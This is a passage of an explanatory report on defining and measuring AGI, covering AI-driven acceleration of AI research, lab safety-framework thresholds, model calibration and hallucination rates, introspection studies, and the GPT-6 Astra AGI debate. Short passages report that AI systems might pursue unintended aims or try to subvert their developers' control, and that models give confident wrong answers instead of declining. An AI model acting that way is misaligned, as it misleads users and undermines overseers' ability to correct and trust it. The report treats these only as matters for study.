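These are good tests, because they make it hard for a company to pass off its engineers' work as the system's own. The levels built on them are less convincing. Level 2, "self-improving AI", requires a positive κ for a week in only one domain. Full AGI requires professional human performance in every family of tasks and a κ above some threshold across domains. But the index can't go above 1, so a system near the top has little left to gain, and its κ falls. Such a system could miss the AGI level because it was already too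 good. Chojecki discusses this effect and offers a rescaled κ, but his default requirement uses the plain one.

The index also assumes that AGI requires self-improvement. Because it is a geometric mean, a system that never revises itself scores zero, however able it is otherwise. But Chojecki departs from this rule in an illustration, giving an agent with no self-revision an index of 0.40.

He also offers a proof that a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will become superintelligent in a finite time. But he assumes that every ability keeps rising at some minimum rate until it reaches the required level, which is most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

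So far the scale is only a specification. Chojecki released no test tasks, set no value for the κ threshold, and used invented numbers for all his results. Even results from real tests would mostly be about agents that tune their own tools and workflows. The scale allows an agent to fine-tune its model, but a system could pass both closure tests without being able to design a successor.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

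The evidence from 2026 is mostly about AI that helps people do research, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80% in June, while The Decoder, covering the same Anthropic report, put it at over 90%.

These figures show who wrote the code but not how useful it was. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. Researchers also do work other than coding. If that work takes half their time and can't go any faster, instant coding would only double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

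Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is more relevant to a closed loop than the code share is, because a closed loop includes choosing the experiments. But choosing one good step is easier than running a project for months, where early choices limit later ones.

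Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to cover research and development as a whole. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work AI was doing, and estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

The 26% is a share of the work and can't be read as a speed-up. If that share used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work. The ratings may also be biased, because the models that produce them are closely related to the model being rated.

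### Has AI made AI progress faster?

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

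That is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has large gaps. The index covers well-specified tasks, which AI does best. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 80% is a judgement, and outsiders can't check the reasons for it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative.

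If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If software normally provides half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three.
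2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In her simple model, labour must therefore speed up by the square of that number, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. She guesses about ten times.

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

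Estimates also differ on how much faster labour must become to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. The same post quotes Anthropic's view that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain Anthropic had observed, or about fortyfold. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so even an accurate productivity figure would leave the pace of progress uncertain.

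### The November forecast

A few days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

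They infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their earlier models had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then extend several trends:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
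| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on Anthropic's data, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them. The full model gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues require it to match their estimate for May as well. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

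Their view has also changed fast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. A forecast that changes this much in three months is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that any existing system can run a closed loop.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies have written AI research into their safety frameworks without waiting for a definition of AGI. The thresholds differ in what they measure.

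| Framework | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind's framework, automation | A system can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
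| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI's framework, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's "High" threshold covers AI that assists people. DeepMind's automation threshold and OpenAI's research agent come much closer to AI that improves itself without human help. None of the five requires a system to be competent at work outside AI research.

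A threshold based on the pace of progress measures the effect people worry about, but a company can confirm that progress has doubled only after it has happened. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by also counting an expected doubling. A threshold based on ability can give an earlier warning, but it requires a good test of research ability.

Anthropic's threshold has already produced a borderline case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that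 the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. That depends partly on whether the second condition requires AI alone to have doubled the pace of progress. Overall progress is about twice as fast, but AI may account for a factor of only 1.7.

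### Why an AGI need not improve itself

Most people could not design or improve an AI model, and many couldn't write a short program. If AGI means roughly human ability, then an AGI need not be able to do AI research, let alone improve itself repeatedly without human help.

Milder kinds of self-improvement are more plausible requirements. Almost every adult can learn an unfamiliar game, and most people adjust their methods, for instance by writing a checklist after forgetting something twice. It is reasonable to expect an AGI to do both, but a test of learning on the job would already cover them.

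Some definitions set a higher standard, requiring an AGI to match specialists in every profession. Such a system would also match AI researchers, so it could help build its successor. These definitions don't need a separate criterion for self-improvement, because it follows from the system's breadth and level of ability, much as it does in Good's argument.

Self-improvement isn't sufficient for AGI either. A compiler that speeds itself up can still only compile programs. A program that learns chess by playing against itself may go from random moves to superhuman play, but it still only plays chess. Even a system that ran a whole AI laboratory might be too narrow to count. AI research happens mostly on computers, and a machine can check many of its results, so a system could become excellent at it and still be unable to organise an office move.

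This possibility is also the best reason to watch for automated AI research separately. A system could start to accelerate its own development before it met most definitions of AGI, so anyone waiting for a verdict on AGI would respond too late. Lifland and colleagues set separate milestones for a superhuman researcher and a system that beats experts at nearly everything for a similar reason, since automated research could speed up the arrival of the second.

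Acceleration would also leave less time to correct mistakes. With an r of 1.5 in the earlier example, the fourth doubling takes about a third as long as the first. In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace. The company fears that rare cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation.

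The warning could be a false alarm. Progress may speed up because a company buys more computers, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A low r would also make the effect fade. Distinguishing these cases takes data that public benchmarks don't provide. The paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends recording how researchers spend their time, how research spending divides between labour and capital such as computers, and how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' control. CSET points out that the public currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

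## Must an AGI know what it does not know?

To get better at something, people first have to notice what they do badly. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Monitoring means judging what one knows and how likely one is to succeed. Control means acting on that judgement, for instance by checking an answer, asking for help, changing method or learning a missing skill. A student who realises that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring, and if she then rereads it more slowly, she is using control.

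### Why definitions of AGI include it

The first book on AGI contains a similar requirement. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Morris and colleagues describe learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help as metacognitive abilities that are "key prerequisites" for generality. They found a similar requirement in two earlier definitions, Murray Shanahan's, which requires that an AGI be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Gary Marcus's, which requires flexibility and resourcefulness.

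No list of skills covers everything someone might ask a general system to do, so it will eventually get a task it can't do or doesn't understand. Suppose a company with two offices in the same city asks a system to organise "the office move". The system can do the job if it asks which office is moving, but it may empty the wrong building if it guesses.

Morris and colleagues focus on what a system can do. This can include metacognition, a system's view of its own thinking, because they treat it as a set of tasks. Testers can see from the outside whether a system asks for help at the right moments.

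DeepMind's 2026 list of ten faculties divides metacognition into three parts:

- Knowledge: what a system knows about itself, such as its limitations, its habits and how it learns.
- Monitoring: estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, judging how well it has learned something, and telling where a piece of information came from.
- Control: correcting errors and choosing how to learn, for example by moving on from material it already knows.

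Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty from metacognition, which includes decisions about learning but not learning itself. They also say that a system's knowledge about itself is in some ways ordinary knowledge. A model may have learned that language models often invent references, yet be unable to tell which of its own are invented. It is therefore more important to test how well a system monitors itself than what it knows about itself.

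### Being accurate and knowing when one is right

Suppose three systems each answer the same 100 questions and state how confident they are in each answer. All three get 60 right.

| System | Confidence in the first 50 answers | Right | Confidence in the other 50 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30 | 60% | 30 |
| B | 90% | 45 | 30% | 15 |
| C | 99% | 45 | 80% | 15 |

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. A and B are perfectly calibrated. C is overconfident by 9 percentage points on the first half and by 50 on the second, an average of 29.5.

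But calibration alone isn't very useful. A gives the same confidence every time, so its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability to make this distinction metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it is how often a system is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A scores 50%, the same as chance, while B and C both score 81%. A developer could repair C by converting its 99% to 90% and its 80% to 30%, but no such conversion would help A.

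This has a practical benefit when a system may decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero. If a system has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half. B answers its first 50 questions and scores 45 − 5 = 40. A answers everything and scores 60 − 40 = 20. C is as good as B at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it is 80% sure even of the weaker half of its answers, so it also answers everything and scores 20.

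If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a right one earns, the rule becomes:

answer only if p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a pharmacist should answer only when more than 90% sure, and otherwise look it up.

### How often do models guess?

On most benchmarks a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so guessing can only help a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

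The firm also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. The other figures come from the firm's tests in late October.

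| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails, not among all questions. If a model with this rate fails 40 questions in 100, it gives a wrong answer to about 24 of them and a partial answer or none to the other 16. Of its 84 full answers, 60 (71%) are right. A model with the same 60 right answers and Argon's 4% rate would give only about two wrong ones, so about 97% of its full answers would be right.

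A low rate does not indicate how much a model knows, let alone how many kinds of task it can do. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. In the current version, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of 8%, far below Astra's.

A high rate isn't proof of poor monitoring either. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and is right 90% of the time, should answer every question under the one-point penalty. It will get ten in 100 wrong and never decline, so its hallucination rate will be 100% even though its calibration is perfect. The rate therefore depends both on how well a model monitors its own answers and on how much risk it takes. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort, so how a developer or user runs a model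 can change the rate a good deal.

The test's net score reflects both knowledge and restraint by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and gets 79% of questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong, or roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. It guesses about as readily as Astra when it doesn't have the answer, but it ranks first because it gets so many questions right. The invented model with 60% right and Argon's guessing rate would score only 58. But if the test deducted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, that cautious model would score about 46 and Fable about −29, unless Fable declined more often if told about the heavier penalty.

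Artificial Analysis (2026) makes a similar choice when it combines tests into its Intelligence Index, where accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Someone who wants a system to work unsupervised might reasonably reverse those weights.

### Can a model learn to predict its own accuracy?

AA-Omniscience records whether a model declines to answer, but not how confident it was. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence directly by having ten openly available models estimate their chance of success before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The study measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

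At first, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yax and colleagues then trained copies of the models to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Some of the gain may come from a change in how the researchers obtained the estimates. The original models had to state a number in words, while the trained copies had an added component that calculated it from the model's internal activity.

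The copies' confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar ones it mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the rest, its consistency is 0.88 on the 0-to-1 measure that Yax and colleagues use, whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

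On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the held-out topics were closer to the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The medical copy never estimated its chance of success at less than 25%, the level of blind guessing, even though its true chance was near zero on the many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

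Training of this kind can therefore teach a model to notice when it is unsure, but may not help it catch a mistake it makes confidently. People have the same weakness. Someone who has always believed Sydney is the capital of Australia will feel no doubt when saying so. The ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the largest models may do better.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better self-monitoring. The findings are mixed across models and tasks, but some of the studies it covers found that reasoning models struggle to use information about their own thinking, and that stronger reasoning can come with less sensitivity to their own errors. A high score on difficult problems therefore can't replace a test of metacognition.

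### Do models read their own states or work them out from the question?

A model might judge its chance of success from something about its own internal state, or it might infer from the question that most models would find it hard. A stranger could guess that you don't know the population of Bhutan, and you might reach the same conclusion about yourself in the same way.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for the first kind of judgement. They gave models questions along with false evidence, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. They used the numbers inside each network as it processed the text to calculate how strongly it represented each of the two competing answers, and sorted the results into three groups. They then showed the model some labelled examples and had it predict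 the group for a new question. They did not show the model its internal numbers or tell it how the groups were defined.

The models predicted correctly between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three groups. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concluded that models can often report on their internal beliefs.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a much simpler system could do the same task. They trained a basic classifier only on representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the network processed them further. The classifier had no access to the inner states that the labels described.

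| What the model or classifier predicts | Model's own prediction | Classifier that sees only the names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

A model could therefore have made its predictions from the question alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also had each model predict the other model's labels on cases where the two differed, to test whether it was using its own states or regularities in the question. This control is sensible, but a model that predicts its own labels better may be relying only on learned information about its own habits, as a person might know that they are bad with African capitals without checking their memory each time.

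Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models, then asked whether they noticed anything. They sometimes did. The models couldn't have inferred this from the question, because it was the same whether or not a pattern was added.

But a model can notice that something is odd without recognizing that someone has altered its internal state. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept and nobody altered its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when explicitly told to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. They may have been detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's model, which isn't accessible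 outside Anthropic, so that model might have passed.

A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, provides evidence on the other side. Plunkett's group trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from the question. The reports might still come from stored knowledge about how the model decides, rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

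Singh and colleagues hold that strong introspection requires both access to internal states and a representation of those states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and so detect tampering very reliably without representing anything about itself. They conclude that current evidence doesn't establish metacognitive monitoring in this sense, though they accept that weaker definitions are easier to satisfy.

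A weaker definition is enough to decide whether a system is an AGI. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, not by its mechanism. People would also struggle to pass the strict test, since psychologists have found that they often make up explanations of their own behaviour and judge whether they will remember something partly by how familiar it feels. The mechanism still matters for predicting where monitoring will fail. A system that infers its chance of success from the kind of question will miss errors peculiar to itself, so testers should look for those.

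### How much metacognition is necessary?

Excellent calibration can't be a requirement for AGI at roughly the human level, because most people don't have it. When psychologists ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the true figure falls outside the range far more often than one time in ten.

Some metacognition is plausibly necessary, though. Almost every adult knows they can't fly an aircraft or recite a stranger's phone number, and will say so rather than try. Most will also stop and ask when an instruction makes no sense. A system that never did this would fail at many ordinary jobs.

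Good calibration isn't sufficient for AGI. A weather model is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain, but it can only forecast the weather. It is doubtful whether such a model has any metacognition, since its forecasts are about the weather rather than its own knowledge. Good calibration is therefore evidence of metacognition but not proof of it, and only weak evidence of AGI.

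Factual questions also test only a small part of what Morris and colleagues ask for. To test whether a system knows when to ask for help, testers could give it a mix of fifty jobs with an essential detail missing and fifty complete ones. They would count how often it failed to ask when it needed to and how often it asked unnecessarily, so that a system couldn't pass by always asking. If people did the same jobs, the testers could set the pass mark at an ordinary level of human judgement. AA-Omniscience's public rankings compare models with one another, so they can't provide such a mark.

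### Metacognition and consciousness

The ability to monitor one's own states is distinct from consciousness, which is subjective awareness, though a system that reports on its own states may seem conscious. Most definitions of AGI leave consciousness out. Morris and colleagues exclude both consciousness and sentience, the ability to have feelings, because they class them as matters of process rather than capability. They add that requiring consciousness would be impractical because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

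The fact that every adult who takes a test is conscious doesn't show that an AGI must be conscious. Every adult also has blood, which an AGI doesn't need. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires consciousness needs to name a task that an unconscious system couldn't do, and testers can then test that task.

Some philosophers connect consciousness with metacognition. In David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. If he is right, the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for, that a model represents its own states, would be relevant to whether the model is conscious. Good calibration would be much weaker evidence, since a weather model can be well calibrated too.

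## Was GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here. Astra was a borderline case under the definitions discussed so far. It met some of them and fell short of at least one, and nobody had run the tests needed to check it against most of the others.

Astra's main new ability was operating ordinary software by itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

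### What Brockman and Huang said

At a press briefing about the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him leaving it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified, and then saying, "I think we're there."

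"We're there" is a claim about what a system can do, so tests could show it to be wrong if people agreed on a definition of AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that a historical claim such as "the AGI era" is hard to falsify, and compares it with the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked many of today's features.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "blurry" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting people's opinions, and he could be right even if Astra failed every serious definition. OpenAI as a company did not claim that Astra was AGI. Its official launch posts listed benchmark results and left the term out, and its chief executive, Sam Altman,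 had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X on 6 September, writing "AGI has arrived." *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, and someone in his position might well have said the same about a model that wasn't an AGI, so his statement is weak evidence, though it could still be true.

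Huang had also said in March that AGI had already been achieved, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune called this measure very unusual, and Huang did not mention it in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that it remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one. Hardly any human has met this measure or Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, according to TechSpot, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but an AI that is general only for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from a narrow one.

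Neither man named a test or a pass mark. The Next Web says Brockman was relying on OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to supply what the two men had left out. It looked for public evidence of how Astra did on each of the tests and frameworks researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game.

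Direct results existed mostly for recent benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. With tools, Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. ARC Prize had tested it independently on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results cover a good range of work, but most have no score for an ordinary adult to compare with, so a reader can't tell whether 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is above or below the human level.

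For two of the oldest proposals, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. In the Imitation Game, a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. GPT-4.5 had done this in an experiment, and a much stronger successor would probably do so too, although it might do worse if its developers had trained it to sound less like a person. The Lovelace Test requires a system to produce something that its designers cannot explain through its design. The result depends partly on how well the designers understand the system, so a company could make its model more likely to pass by studying it less.

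Astra was not directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions. Some older tests need equipment that a language model lacks. The "coffee test", which Scientific American says people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make coffee. Astra couldn't attempt this without a robot, and definitions limited to cognitive tasks don't require it. The more serious gaps are in mental abilities. AGI Society found evaluations of Astra in areas from reasoning and browsing to cybersecurity and professional work, but none that tested whether it could remember things for weeks, understand other people or get better at a job over several months.

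### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

AGI Society also included a list that Marcus had cited in his response to Huang. It comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and said that four suit ordinary adults, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. In the order of their list, the groups appear to be these:

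| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
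| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. The judges may allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

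That is a sensible description of what a pass would show, but a failure would show much less. The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system must do at least two of the last four to reach eight. Roytburg presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do, but it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do. A system could match an ordinary person on every task and still score four.

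Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right about Huang's post, though evidence existed elsewhere. Forrester complains that Marcus had helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then switched to a list that partly describes superintelligence. That list comes from the bet, which is older than the definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder standard in response to Astra. But the list is still harder to meet, and the definition he had signed would have been a fairer test of Huang's claim.

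No panel has judged Astra on the ten tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the video-game task, but they are small grid puzzles, and the bet covers almost any new game. Astra has also turned at least one major proof into checkable form, but the judges would want it to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Who disagreed, and who thought the label fair

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is close to Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which people spend months looking for a gap in what the system can do. If Walsh is right, Astra fails that test as Legg states it. Whether it also falls below the human level depends on how many such gaps there are. Walsh added that he would be amazed if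 Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, but most definitions of AGI don't require that.

Rebecca Johnson also rejected the claim, arguing that no definition or measurement is stable enough to support it. She is right that a high benchmark score can't by itself establish a new category of intelligence. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra is *not* an AGI either, so her argument supports leaving the question open.

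Several others thought Astra lacked originality. Goertzel saw no creative spark in it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said there wasn't yet enough evidence that it was an AGI. According to Bauschard, Knoop sees invention as the major remaining gap, because Astra can pursue goals in an unfamiliar setting but nobody has shown that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. This may be the most important ability AI still lacks, but most people never start a research programme either.

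The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that, by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". When he asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. An AGI shouldn't need constant supervision for this kind of job. However, Halperin used GPT-5.6, not Astra, so his trial doesn't show whether Astra would need the same supervision.

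Halperin also reasons that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by one percentage point, interest rates after inflation should rise by about one point too. Astra's release hardly moved these rates. This reflects what investors expect to happen to the economy, but they could accept that Astra has human-level ability and still doubt that businesses will change much because of it.

On the other side, Forrester declared that AGI had arrived. To its credit, it had published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It judged that Astra barely met the criterion for learning, clearly met the one for tools, and was weak at collaboration. Yet the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system to be effective only "within a specific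 domain under close supervision". A system that could only write software might qualify, so reaching this stage is not enough to establish general intelligence.

Other people who accept the label think AGI came earlier. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it arrived with the first large language models. In the spring, before Astra existed, Semafor reported that the physicist who invented the term had also said AGI was already here. Bauschard instead called Astra "proto-AGI". He thought it had made real advances in computer use and rapid learning, but that the public evidence did not show human-level ability across the full range of real life or superiority at most economically valuable work.

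### A model, its harness or a whole company

People who argued about "Astra" sometimes meant the model alone and sometimes the model with its harness. Some of the evidence they cited in September came from a different OpenAI model.

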